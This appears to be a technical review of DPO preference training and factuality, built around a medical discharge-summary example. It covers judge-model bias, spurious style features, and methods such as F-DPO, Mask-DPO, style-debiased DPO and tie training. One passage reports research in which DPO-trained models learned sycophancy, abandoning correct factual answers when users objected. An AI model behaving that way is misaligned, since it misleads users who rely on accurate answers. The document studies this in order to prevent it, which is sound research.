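Both tests measure agreement with people, so they can't detect mistakes that people share. If hurried annotators usually miss a wrong dose in a confident summary, a judge model that misses it too will pass easily. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when people agree clearly more often than they would by chance, but people can agree on a wrong answer. For factual labels, the annotators in the test should be experts with the source in front of them.

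Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) compared judge models with such experts in Rwanda, though in a field where much depends on local knowledge. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, five models and six clinicians rated answers to community health workers' questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. According to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the clinicians were senior doctors with at least three years of experience and earned about $9 per answer. The most expensive model cost about 12 cents per answer.

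The best single model, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on four criteria. A weighted combination of three models matched them on five, but a simple average of all five models matched them on only one. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. The clinicians found some demographic bias in the answers, but almost none of the models' ratings indicated any. The models date from 2025 and were given simple prompts, so newer ones may do better.

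These results are partly better for preference pairs than they look, because DPO uses only the ranking of two outputs, and a judge that is equally harsh on both still ranks them correctly. A preference for length is more harmful because it affects the ranking. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher rating were 1.20 times as high for the clinicians and GPT-5, 2.57 times as high for Claude and 3.38 times as high for Gemini. The model that best matched the clinicians' scores could therefore still choose a longer summary with the wrong dose.

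Asking the judge model more specific questions may help. Williams and colleagues note that a judge model reportedly matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested in HealthBench, for which physicians wrote separate criteria for each case. For the discharge note, such a criterion might be "gives the metoprolol dose as 25 mg twice daily", and a preference for length would have little effect on the judge's answer.

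A German study, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), compared six open models with hospital experts as judges of discharge summaries. When a model had to choose between a summary by a doctor and one by a language model, reversing their order changed its choice in 17 to 34 per cent of cases. The changes more often favoured the language model's summary. In a case study, replacing the experts with a judge model changed the winner in 41.7 per cent of comparisons. A developer can reduce the effect of order by asking the judge in both orders and dropping pairs with inconsistent answers, but this doesn't remove a consistent preference for text by language models.

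The best model configuration at finding clinically harmful errors in patient letters found 90 per cent of them, while the worst found 13 per cent. However, the best one also agreed least with the experts overall, presumably because it raised many false alarms. This may be a good trade for preference pairs, since a false alarm may only mean discarding a usable pair, whereas a missed error can put the wrong dose in the chosen output.

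## How differences in style become part of what is learned

DPO's training data doesn't include the reason for each choice, so the model can learn from the length, layout or tone of the chosen outputs as well as from their accuracy. How strongly it learns each feature at first depends on the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected outputs.

### The first step follows the average difference

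Suppose a list of numbers, called features, describes each output: its length, whether it has headings, whether its doses are right. In the simplest kind of model, the log-probability of an output is a weighted sum of its features, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Write θ for how far training has changed the weights, and d for the features of the chosen output minus those of the rejected one. The constant cancels, so the margin is M = θ · d and the loss for one pair is

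L = −log σ(β · θ · d).

At the start of training θ is zero and σ(0) is one half. Averaged over all pairs, the gradient is then

∇L = −(β/2) · μ,

where μ is the average of d. The first step against this gradient changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in its feature. The formula has no term for whether the feature is relevant. A neural network has no fixed list of features, but its first step has the same form, with the gradient of each output's log-probability in place of the list.

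In an invented example, the chosen output is longer in 70 of a developer's 100 preference pairs and more accurate in 55. If each pair counts as +1 when the chosen output has more of a feature and −1 when the rejected one does, the average difference is (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.4 for length and (55 − 45) / 100 = 0.1 for accuracy. If both features have the same scale, the first training step favours length four times as strongly as accuracy. The imbalance could well be worse in a real network, because length is easier to represent than the accuracy of a dose.

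Later steps don't necessarily correct this. Suppose the 100 pairs divide as follows:

| How the two outputs differ | Pairs | Longer output chosen |
|---|---|---|
| One is both longer and more accurate | 55 | 40 |
| One is longer, the other more accurate | 45 | 30 |

To match these choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores for length and accuracy must add up to log(40/15) = 0.98, and the length score minus the accuracy score must equal log(30/15) = 0.69. The scores are therefore 0.84 for length and 0.14 for accuracy, so the ratio has grown from four to almost six. A model that scored only these two features would give the long discharge summary, which has the wrong dose, a two-in-three chance of beating the short one.

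### When irrelevant features keep their weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when this happens in general. They divide features into causal ones, which determine how good an output really is, and spurious ones, which only accompany the choices in the training data. Their result rests on these assumptions:

- The log-probability is a weighted sum of features, as above.
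- Changing only the spurious features would never change a person's preference.
- β · M stays well below 1, so that σ is close to a straight line.
- No feature's difference is an exact combination of the others.

Under these conditions, training settles where

Σ · θ = (2/β) · μ.

Σ is a table that records, for every two features, the average product of their differences. By the theorem, the spurious features generically end up with non-zero weights if they differ on average between chosen and rejected outputs, as length does in the example, or if they correlate with causal features. If accurate outputs tend to be longer, some of the weight that belongs to accuracy can go to length instead, even when chosen outputs are not longer on average than rejected ones.

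The word "generically" allows for exceptions, one of which is important. If annotators judged by accuracy alone, and the model had a feature that captured accuracy perfectly, the two effects would cancel. The first step would still favour length wherever accurate outputs were longer, but later steps would undo this. But then the average difference in length could be no larger than the average difference in accuracy. In the example it is four times as large, so the annotators must have responded to length itself or to something that comes with it, such as completeness. Real models also represent accuracy only roughly, so length can serve as a substitute.

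More pairs of the same kind don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the same μ and Σ. The harm appears when the correlation between the spurious features and quality changes after training. Moya and colleagues tested this by training a language model to pick the better of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, while details such as the size of the lobby and the age of the building were only correlated with quality in the training data. After DPO, the model was right 92 per cent of the time on similar pairs, 74 per cent when the correlation was removed and 64 per cent when it was reversed. Because the researchers planted these correlations, the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is in real preference data.

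Real data does contain such differences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a public collection used to train reward models. Annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none. Although the preference for jargon was small, reward models trained on the collection later chose differently from most people on more than half of the test pairs in which one answer was a version of the other with more jargon. In seven other datasets, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) traced most of the predictable part of people's choices to a few features that people can interpret. Reddit users, for example, preferred informality.

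DPO may be especially prone to this problem. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of scoring outputs. One uses the language model's own probabilities, as DPO does, and the other adds a separate scoring layer. With the same data and loss, the first relied more on superficial cues in the wording and often generalised worse.

### Looking inside the model

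In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried to observe directly which features preference training uses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a language model's internal activity at one layer as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as computer code or flattery. Raising or lowering a feature changes what the model writes.

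The researchers froze two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a small add-on that could only raise or lower these features at each token. They trained it on UltraFeedback using SimPO, a loss related to DPO that has no reference model and divides each log-probability by the output's length. Because the add-on could change nothing but the features, the researchers could see what it had learned.

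A language model sorted the features by their written descriptions. "Style" features concerned things like punctuation, lists and formatting marks, while "alignment" features concerned ideas like ethics, safety and honesty. In the smaller model, the add-on raised the share of style features among the active ones by 155 per cent and lowered the share of alignment features by 44 per cent. In the larger model, the style share rose by 256 per cent and the alignment share fell by 54 per cent.

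A feature can be active without mattering, so the researchers also switched off the add-on's control of each group and measured how much of the training loss came back:

| | Loss, 2 billion parameters | Loss, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| After training | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
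| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Per feature, style features lowered the loss about 37 times as much as alignment features in the smaller model and nearly six times as much in the larger one. But in the larger model, more than half of the improvement remained with both groups switched off, so most of what the add-on had learned there was neither style nor alignment by this classification.

Ferrao and colleagues then trained new add-ons that had no access to style features. Scores on TruthfulQA rose from 56.1 to 60.1 for the smaller model, but only from 62.1 to 62.8 for the larger one. The smaller model's gain suggests that learning style, which is easy, can displace learning that would have made the model more truthful. The larger model's gain is too small to add much evidence.

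The method has serious limits. The add-on acts at a single layer, both models are small, and the language model's sorting of the features matched people's only moderately. The trained models also wrote very badly. The larger one's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.7 per cent to zero. Ordinary SimPO training, which changes all the weights, left the same model's mathematics intact, so training the add-on may have produced a cruder solution than normal training would. A feature that responds to text about honesty may also have nothing to do with whether a particular claim is true, such as whether 50 mg is the right dose. The study is good evidence that a model can easily lower a preference loss through style, but weaker evidence about how much ordinary DPO depends on style.

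### Why specialised fields are exposed

Medical and legal developers often pair an expert's text with a model's, as Hao and colleagues did with hospital ultrasound reports. Experts at the same institution tend to follow a house template, with fixed headings, a fixed order and local abbreviations. If every chosen output follows the template and no rejected output does, the average difference between chosen and rejected outputs is 1 for the template. For accuracy, it is only the share of pairs in which the model made a mistake, so the template outweighs accuracy more when the model is already good.

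Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) describe this problem in *Style-Debiased DPO*, where they trained a model on general-knowledge facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. They then built preference pairs, using reference answers in a common format as the chosen outputs and the model's own answers to the same questions as the rejected ones. Only 14.8 per cent of the rejected answers were factually wrong. In the other pairs, DPO trained the model against correct answers because of their phrasing. The model's accuracy fell from 88.5 to 73.8 per cent, and on the newest facts from 89.2 to 62.0 per cent. This is a single training run outside medicine and law, but a hospital that paired its own summaries with those of a fairly accurate model would create the same conditions.

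Two models as writers can cause similar trouble. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied pairs in which a larger model always writes the chosen output and a smaller one the rejected output. Suppose a feature appears in a share p of the larger model's outputs and a share q of the smaller one's. Someone who saw only that feature, and guessed when it gave no clue, could identify the chosen output with probability

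1/2 + |p − q| / 2.

In the earlier invented example, 90 per cent of chosen outputs and 10 per cent of rejected ones had headings, while 95 per cent of chosen outputs and 85 per cent of rejected ones had correct doses. Headings alone would therefore identify the chosen output 90 per cent of the time, and correct doses alone would do so 55 per cent of the time.

The outputs of two actual models can be just as easy to tell apart. With two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the chosen output was longer in 82 per cent of pairs, compared with 55 per cent in a dataset where a judge model had ranked answers from many models. The outputs of two OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, hardly differed in length. But on mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues could still largely separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones by formatting alone for one such pair, and could separate them perfectly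 for another pair of models.

They also trained a small OLMo 2 model on both kinds of data. The judged dataset raised its TruthfulQA score by 4.5 points, while datasets from single pairs of models raised it by 0.3 on average. The judge may explain much of that difference. But when they drew outputs from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of the four models they tested improved somewhat more than with single pairs. Using outputs from only two models therefore seems to be part of the problem.

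The sources of the chosen and rejected texts can also differ in ways that no reader would notice in a single pair. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct factual answer when the user objected. The larger Qwen3 model did this 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. After DPO with the larger model's texts as the chosen outputs, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model abandoned 35 per cent of its correct answers, up from about 12 per cent. With the labels reversed, it abandoned 0.6 per cent.

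Yet the training data contained no example of a model giving in to a mistaken user. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious pairs with little effect, which suggests that many pairs across the dataset each contributed slightly to the tendency. This is worrying for a medical developer, because a doctor could approve every pair and the trained model might still abandon a correct answer about a metoprolol dose when someone questioned it.

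### When style carries professional content

A model should learn some of what looks like style, because it is correct practice. A lawyer who writes "arguably" may be giving the client essential information. A fixed report format makes a radiologist account for each organ in turn, and a family doctor will find the metoprolol dose faster if it always appears under the same heading. Moya and colleagues' second assumption, that changing a spurious feature never changes a person's preference, fails for features like these. The theory assumes that features have already been divided into causal and spurious, so someone who knows the field has to divide them.

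Curci and colleagues answer one form of this objection. They argue that if a task required a certain format, both outputs would use it, so the format would not show which one was chosen. Any difference in format must therefore reflect who wrote each one. But this assumes that both writers know the rules. A general model that has never seen a hospital's template will leave out its headings, and pairs that teach it to include them are useful. The argument is more convincing after SFT on the hospital's own texts, when the model should already follow the template.

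Readers may also want the style that models learn. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with people about jargon, but the same models disagreed with the majority on only about 15 per cent of pairs that tested a preference for lists. If a model will only write for one hospital, with one template, the link between format and quality may never change. The remaining danger is that format outweighs accuracy when the two conflict, for example when the better-presented summary has the wrong dose.

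Appropriate hedging is harder to teach than a template because it depends on the case. If chosen outputs hedge more than rejected ones on average, the first step of training favours hedging in general, and the model may start to write "probably 25 mg" where the note is definite. If annotators prefer assertive text, the model may instead learn to turn "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". Either change makes the summary unfaithful to the note.

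A developer could avoid both errors by balancing the pairs, as Zheng and colleagues did with their fact-checking labels. The developer would choose the hedged summary for uncertain diagnoses and the plain summary for an equal number of firm ones, so that chosen and rejected summaries contain the same amount of hedging on average.

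## Labels and losses that target facts

Balancing preference pairs by hand works only for the stylistic features a developer has thought of. Researchers have therefore tried to give DPO information about factuality that ordinary pairs don't contain. Some label the outputs for factuality and change the loss to use those labels, while others add pairs that differ only in style.

### Swapping pairs and requiring a larger margin

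The simplest label marks a whole output as true or false. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, use such labels in a method called F-DPO. If the chosen output is false and the rejected one is true, the method swaps them. It then sets D to 1 for every pair with a true chosen output and a false rejected one, and to 0 for pairs whose labels match. The loss is

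L = −log σ(β · (M − λ · D)),

where λ is a positive constant, set to 100 in the main experiments. When D is 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss. When D is 1, the margin M has to reach 100 before the loss falls to 0.693, the value at which ordinary DPO starts.

If the hurried annotator had chosen the long summary of the discharge note, the swap would make the short one the chosen output. The larger margin that F-DPO requires then makes the training signal about twice as strong at the start, and the signal hardly weakens as M grows to 50. With β at 0.1, the factor σ(−β · M) in the ordinary DPO gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.007 over that range, while the corresponding factor in F-DPO falls only from almost 1 to 0.993. The signal still applies to every token, so the true statement about the repeat X-ray becomes less likely along with the wrong dose.

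Chaduvula and colleagues started from about 80,000 general preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label each output. They also had a language model insert two or three errors into true answers to produce more false ones. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs, of which 20,000 had a true chosen output and a false rejected one.

Under the labelling instructions, an output counted as false if it contained any error or any vague or unverifiable statement, or if it left out critical facts. By that standard, the short summary could count as false too, because it omits the repeat X-ray. Both summaries would have the same label, so F-DPO would not swap them, and the model would learn from the hurried annotator's preference for the summary with the wrong dose.

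GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained models, rating the factuality of each answer from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
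| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models. F-DPO gave a lower rate than standard DPO for all seven, and a lower rate than the original model for all except Gemma-2-2B.

Using the same judge model for labels and scores makes these figures hard to interpret. On a sample of outputs, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated well with people's (0.8), but it seems to have rated more than facts. In one example, a user asked how to settle a divorce without lawyers or the authorities noticing. GPT-4o-mini gave the standard DPO model's compliant answer 1 out of 10 for factuality, on the grounds that it promoted illegal behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more cautious answers. Qwen3-8B's helpfulness score also rose from 4.8 to 7.1 on the same test, so many of its original answers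 were probably poor in ways that had little to do with false claims.

The large gain for Qwen3-8B did not carry over to the 805 general prompts of AlpacaEval, where its hallucination rate rose from only 0.017 before training to 0.030 after F-DPO, or about ten more hallucinated answers. Most of the other models also had low rates on these prompts and changed little.

TruthfulQA provides better evidence, because its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0 to 58.5 per cent, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2. Chaduvula and colleagues report TruthfulQA results for only one of the seven models.

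They also tested the two parts of the method separately. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone lowered standard DPO's rate from 0.302 to 0.280, the margin requirement alone to 0.150, and both together to 0.084. The margin requirement can help without swapping because D is −1 for a pair in the wrong order. The loss then depends on M + 100 and is close to zero, so the pair has almost no effect on training. For Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone worked about as well as the full method.

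### Learning from selected sentences

If a long summary contains one wrong dose and nine true claims, a single label for the whole summary can't show which claim is wrong. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore label each sentence. They had Llama-3.1-8B write several answers to each question and checked them with ANAH-v2, a model trained to find false sentences. They used the answer with the largest share of correct sentences as the chosen output and the one with the smallest share as the rejected output.

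The loss uses only some of these sentences. Let A be the sum of the log-ratios of the correct sentences in the chosen output, and B the sum for the incorrect sentences in the rejected output. Then

L = −log σ(β · (A − B)).

Training no longer directly makes false sentences in the chosen output more likely or true sentences in the rejected output less likely.

In the earlier numerical example, the short summary had a log-ratio of +2 and the long one −3. Suppose the long summary's three sentences contribute −0.5, −0.5 and −2. Both sentences of the short summary are correct, so A is 2. Only the last sentence of the long summary is wrong, so B is −2. The masked margin is 4, compared with 5 for ordinary DPO, and the long summary's true sentences about pneumonia and oxygen levels no longer affect the loss. But training still pushes down the probability of the visit to the family doctor and the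 repeat X-ray, because they share a sentence with the wrong dose.

Gu and colleagues trained the model on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics from the same collection, ANAH. They also tested it on 183 requests for biographies, a task not in the training data. The ANAH-v2 score is the percentage of correct sentences, and FActScore is the percentage of correct facts.

| Training | ANAH questions, ANAH-v2 | ANAH questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore |
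|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| DPO with FActScore labels | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 |
| DPO with ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4 | 23.4 | – |
| Mask-DPO with ANAH-v2 labels | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 |

The best-known result is a rise from 49.2 to 77.5, but ANAH-v2 produced both the training labels and those scores. On the same questions, FActScore rose only from 19.4 to 25.6. Masking itself added 9 points by ANAH-v2's scoring and 2 by FActScore, so it seems to help, though probably by less than 9 points.

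In the biographies, the average number of wrong facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, and the number of correct facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2. Much of the gain in precision came from saying less. This is unsurprising, since the masked loss raises the probability of correct sentences only, and a sentence with few details is more likely to be correct. Tian and colleagues' method, DPO with FActScore labels, kept 15.9 correct facts per biography, and its precision was only 1.4 points lower. Gu and colleagues didn't test ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2 labels on biographies, so masking's contribution there is unclear.

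Masking doesn't remove the need for well-matched pairs. When a different model wrote both outputs, the ANAH-v2 score reached only 59.4. When Llama wrote the chosen outputs with a reference document and the rejected ones without it, the score fell to 39.4, below that of the untrained model. The number of sentences in its answers more than doubled, so the model had apparently learned to write as if it had a document. Kang and colleagues had more success with chosen biographies written with search, so access to a source while writing isn't always harmful.

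Training on one question about each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0, while training on three questions about each of 894 topics gave 65.0. A medical developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to cover more conditions than to ask more questions about each one.

### Inverting pairs that differ only in style

Masking removes some sentences from the loss, but the remaining ones can still differ in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara try to cancel the effect of style across the whole dataset. As in their experiment on changing facts, the chosen outputs are reference answers and the rejected ones are the model's own. A judge model scores each rejected output from 0 to 1 on how well it agrees with the facts, and outputs that score below 0.5 count as wrong.

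If the rejected output is wrong, the pair has the ordinary DPO loss. If it is right, the method inverts the pair, so that training favours the model's own answer. The losses are

- L = −log σ(β · M) when the rejected output is wrong
- L = −w · log σ(−β · M) when the rejected output is right

with w = p / (1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected output.

Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate this with five pairs, two with a wrong rejected output and three that differ only in style. Each pair pushes the model one unit towards the chosen style, and the first two also push it one unit towards the facts. Ordinary DPO gives a total of 5 for style and 2 for facts. Dropping the three style-only pairs would still leave 2 for style. With inversion, p is 0.4 and w is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The style total becomes 2 − 3 · (2/3) = 0, and the factual total stays at 2.

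The general proof has the same structure. Write the margin of a pair as M = F + S, where F comes from the difference in facts and S from the difference in style. At the start of training, an ordinary pair contributes −(β/2) · (∇F + ∇S) to the gradient, and an inverted pair contributes w · (β/2) · (∇F + ∇S). With N pairs, the coefficients of the style terms add up to a multiple of

p · N − w · (1 − p) · N = 0.

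This result depends on some strong assumptions:

- The effects of facts and style on the margin simply add up.
- The style part is the same in every pair, because all the chosen outputs follow one template and one model wrote all the rejected ones.
- The gradient is the average over all pairs at the very start of training.

The remaining signal is purely about correct facts only if the inverted pairs also contain no factual difference. None of these conditions holds exactly. For example, rejected outputs vary widely in length, and the log-ratios of a longer output are summed over more tokens. Inversion also can't fully separate facts from style if wrong answers tend to have their own style.

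In an invented example, a hospital pairs doctors' summaries as chosen outputs with a model's summaries as rejected ones, and 15 of the 100 model summaries contain an error. Then w is 15/85, or about 0.18. A pair in which the model doubled the metoprolol dose would be one of the 15, so it would still train the model to prefer the doctor's summary. Each of the other 85 pairs would push the model weakly back towards its own way of writing.

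### The results on QuALITY

Yamamoto and Kawahara tested the method on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They first continued pretraining Llama-3-8B on synthetic text based on 265 articles, most of them stories. They then trained it on 52,582 preference pairs. In about a third of these pairs, the judge model had marked the rejected output as wrong. In the test, the trained model had to answer 4,609 questions from memory.

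| Preference training | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.21% | – |
| DPO, original settings | 52.77% | 47.01% |
| DPO, smaller training steps | 56.01% | 54.64% |
| The same, only pairs with a wrong rejected output | 56.13% | 55.64% |
| SamPO | 57.32% | 57.32% |
| Style-debiased DPO, smaller training steps | 59.17% | 57.98% |

Standard DPO at its original settings made the model worse, partly because the model no longer gave many of its answers in a usable format. Smaller training steps prevented most of the damage but brought no real improvement. SamPO, a version of DPO that corrects only for length by comparing equal numbers of tokens from the two outputs, gained 1.1 points, so length was part of the problem but probably not all of it.

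The researchers attribute the gain to inversion because accuracy fell to 55.82 per cent when they removed it. But the version without inversion used the larger training steps, and the full method reached only 56.61 per cent with those, so the comparison isn't quite fair. A better comparison is with standard DPO, which reached 56.13 per cent when trained with the smaller steps on only the pairs whose rejected output was wrong. The full method scored 3 points higher, which still supports inversion.

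The gain varied between runs. With three random seeds, the best accuracies during training were 59.17, 59.91 and 56.57 per cent, an average of 58.55 with a standard deviation of 1.75. At its best, the weakest run was only 0.36 points better than no preference training. At the end of training the average was 56.83 per cent, and one of the three runs had fallen below the starting accuracy. Reporting the best point in each run therefore makes the method look more reliable than it is, although the researchers reported the other methods the same way.

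Style-debiased DPO also greatly changed the model's writing style. Answers averaged 28 words before preference training, 15 after standard DPO with the smaller steps, and 200 at the best point of style-debiased DPO. The rejected outputs were longer than the chosen ones in at least 98 per cent of pairs, and inversion made the longer output the favoured one in two-thirds of pairs. The cancellation applies only to the first step, and the change in length shows how far later training can move away from it.

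The new model's longer answers may have helped. It usually recalled part of the story before choosing an answer, while the others mostly gave only a letter or option. It consistently got 443 questions right that both the model without preference training and the standard DPO model got wrong, and its recalled text typically contained the answer. It also missed 303 questions that both of the others got right, often after confidently giving a wrong version of the story. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning a useful style rather than from a cleaner signal about facts.

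Inversion caused another problem in early experiments. Every chosen output ended with an answer line followed by a hidden marker that makes the program stop. Because most pairs were inverted, training made that marker less likely, and the model repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara excluded the marker from the loss, which reduced the repetition, but 14 per cent of answers still ran to the limit at the end of training.

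### Adding pairs that are equally good

The pairs that Yamamoto and Kawahara invert are close to what Moya and colleagues call ties, pairs in which both outputs are equally good but differ in irrelevant features. Their method, tie training, adds ties to the ordinary pairs and chooses the winner of each tie by a coin toss, without changing the DPO loss. For the discharge note, a tie could pair the short summary with a version that makes exactly the same claims in flowing sentences.

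A random label might seem useless, but it penalises any strong preference between the two outputs. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss for a tie is

L = −½ · log σ(β · M) − ½ · log σ(−β · M).

The average loss is lowest, at 0.693, when M is zero. If the model strongly favours flowing sentences, so that β · M is 2, it is 1.127. Training on the tie therefore reduces the preference for flowing sentences. It has no direct effect on the model's preference between doses, because both outputs give the same dose.

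In the simple model where the log-probability is a weighted sum of features, the effect has a formula. Let a be the share of ordinary pairs in the combined data. Let v be the average squared difference in an irrelevant feature in the ordinary pairs, and t the average squared difference in the ties. If the irrelevant features all vary equally and independently of one another, tie training multiplies their overall weight by at most

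a · v / (a · v + (1 − a) · t).

Suppose a fifth of the pairs are ties, and their differences in length are typically twice as large as in ordinary pairs. Then a is 0.8 and t is 4v, so the weight on length falls by at least half. Ties with large differences in style are therefore the most useful. Their labels must be random, because always choosing the plainer text would teach the model a new preference for plainer text, but the two texts in a tie don't need to be exactly equal in quality.

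Moya and colleagues tested tie training on their hotel task, where features such as lobby size correlated with quality in the training data but didn't determine it. Tie training raised accuracy from 64.2 to 86.7 per cent when that correlation was reversed and from 74.0 to 82.9 per cent when it was removed. Accuracy on pairs like those in the training data stayed at 92 per cent. Oddly, after tie training the model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which weaker reliance on irrelevant features doesn't explain by itself.

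Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that random labels weaken the effect of the ordinary pairs' average style difference without removing the difference, while inversion is meant to cancel it completely. The cancellation works only if the style difference is about the same in every pair. Nobody has yet compared the two methods directly, for example by replacing the labels on Yamamoto and Kawahara's inverted pairs with random ones.

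### Choosing which ties to add

Many ties have little effect because the model is already indifferent between their two outputs. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) look for the ties with the largest effect. Their most precise method estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features, which requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of how the rest of the model would adjust.

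A cheaper method only needs the probabilities that the two models give to each output:

1. Train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs alone.
2. Compute its margin M for every available tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest margins, ignoring the sign.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

A large margin on a tie means the model strongly prefers one output for reasons that shouldn't matter. The researchers prove that, under some assumptions about how the ties vary, ranking by margin is the best method on average and for small changes when only the margins are known.

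The researchers tested both methods on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One task was another version of the hotel choice. In the other, safe answers were always better than unsafe ones, and the researchers inserted blue diamond symbols so that safe answers usually had more of them in the training data. When they reversed these correlations, 500 ties selected by margin gave 92.1 per cent accuracy on hotels, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 random ties. On the diamond task, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent. The method that takes less compute did about as well as the more precise one on hotels and better on the diamond task.

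In these tasks, the researchers knew exactly which features were irrelevant and could change them without changing anything else. Making a discharge summary more fluent without changing a claim is harder than deleting a diamond from an answer. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties from natural text, and neither paper on ties tests whether the trained models state more true facts.

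### What each method needs

These methods require different work from annotators, or from the programs that replace them.

| Method | Information needed | For the discharge-note pair |
|---|---|---|
| F-DPO | A true-or-false label for each output | 2 labels |
| Mask-DPO | A true-or-false label for each sentence | 5 labels |
| Style-debiased DPO | A trusted chosen output and a label for the rejected one | 1 label |
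| Tie training | Extra pairs in which both outputs are equally good | No labels, but at least one new pair |

Of the three methods that use factuality labels, style-debiased DPO needs the fewest, but it assumes that every question already has a correct written answer. Mask-DPO needs the most labels, which would be expensive if doctors had to supply them. Tie training doesn't correct existing pairs. If annotators often chose the summary with the wrong dose because it was fluent, ties would reduce the model's preference for fluency, but the ordinary pairs would still train it to prefer summaries with wrong doses.

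### When the factuality label is wrong

If a checker misses the wrong dose in the long summary, F-DPO counts both summaries as true and keeps the annotator's choice, right or wrong. It is worse if the checker also wrongly marks the short summary as false. F-DPO then treats the long summary, wrong dose included, as the chosen output and trains for a large margin in its favour. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 50, it would push about 150 times as hard as ordinary DPO on the same mislabelled pair.

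The checker's mistakes do less damage in Mask-DPO because each affects only one sentence. If the checker misses the wrong dose, no sentence in the long summary is marked as false. Gu and colleagues discard such pairs, so the model learns nothing from them. A missed error in a chosen output is more serious because training then makes the false sentence more likely.

When the judge model misses an error, style-debiased DPO inverts the pair and trains the model towards its own wrong answer. If, for example, 40 of 100 rejected outputs are wrong and the judge misses 10 of them, p is 0.3 and w is 0.43. The style total is still zero (30 − 70 · 0.43, apart from rounding), but the factual total falls from 40 to about 26 (30 − 10 · 0.43). If the labels were random, the factual signal would also cancel, and the model would on average learn nothing from the pairs.

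Real mistakes are rarely random. If a judge model regularly overlooks wrong doses in fluent text, the method will invert most of those pairs and make that kind of error more likely. Access to the source makes a large difference. On the multiple-choice pairs for QuALITY, the judge model marked about 11 per cent of rejected outputs as wrong when it saw only the two answers, and about 33 per cent when it also saw the source text. Some of the additional cases may not have been false, because the second score also depended on nuance and how closely the answer followed the source's wording. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not have people check either score.

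False ties cause a related problem. If a checker missed the difference in dose and the developer treated the two summaries of the discharge note as a tie, the random label would push the model towards scoring 25 mg and 50 mg equally. Selecting ties by margin could make this worse, because a model that has learned to recognise the right dose will have a large margin on this pair, and the method is therefore likely to select it.

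A comment on the blog post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* considers a judge who can recognise good answers only imperfectly, even with great effort. The reply accepts that tie training can't take a model beyond what a careful judge can see. It can still reduce the weight of features that impress only a careless judge. Since a few hundred well-chosen ties may be enough, a hospital could have a doctor check both outputs in each tie against the discharge note before training.

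## Whether preference training adds knowledge or changes how it is used

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but states something else. Preference training could reduce either kind of error, and a rise in accuracy doesn't show which kind it reduced. A hospital choosing between collecting more medical text and more preference pairs needs to know this.

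### Storage and access

Yamamoto and Kawahara write the chance of a correct answer as a product:

P(correct) = P(stored) · P(stated | stored).

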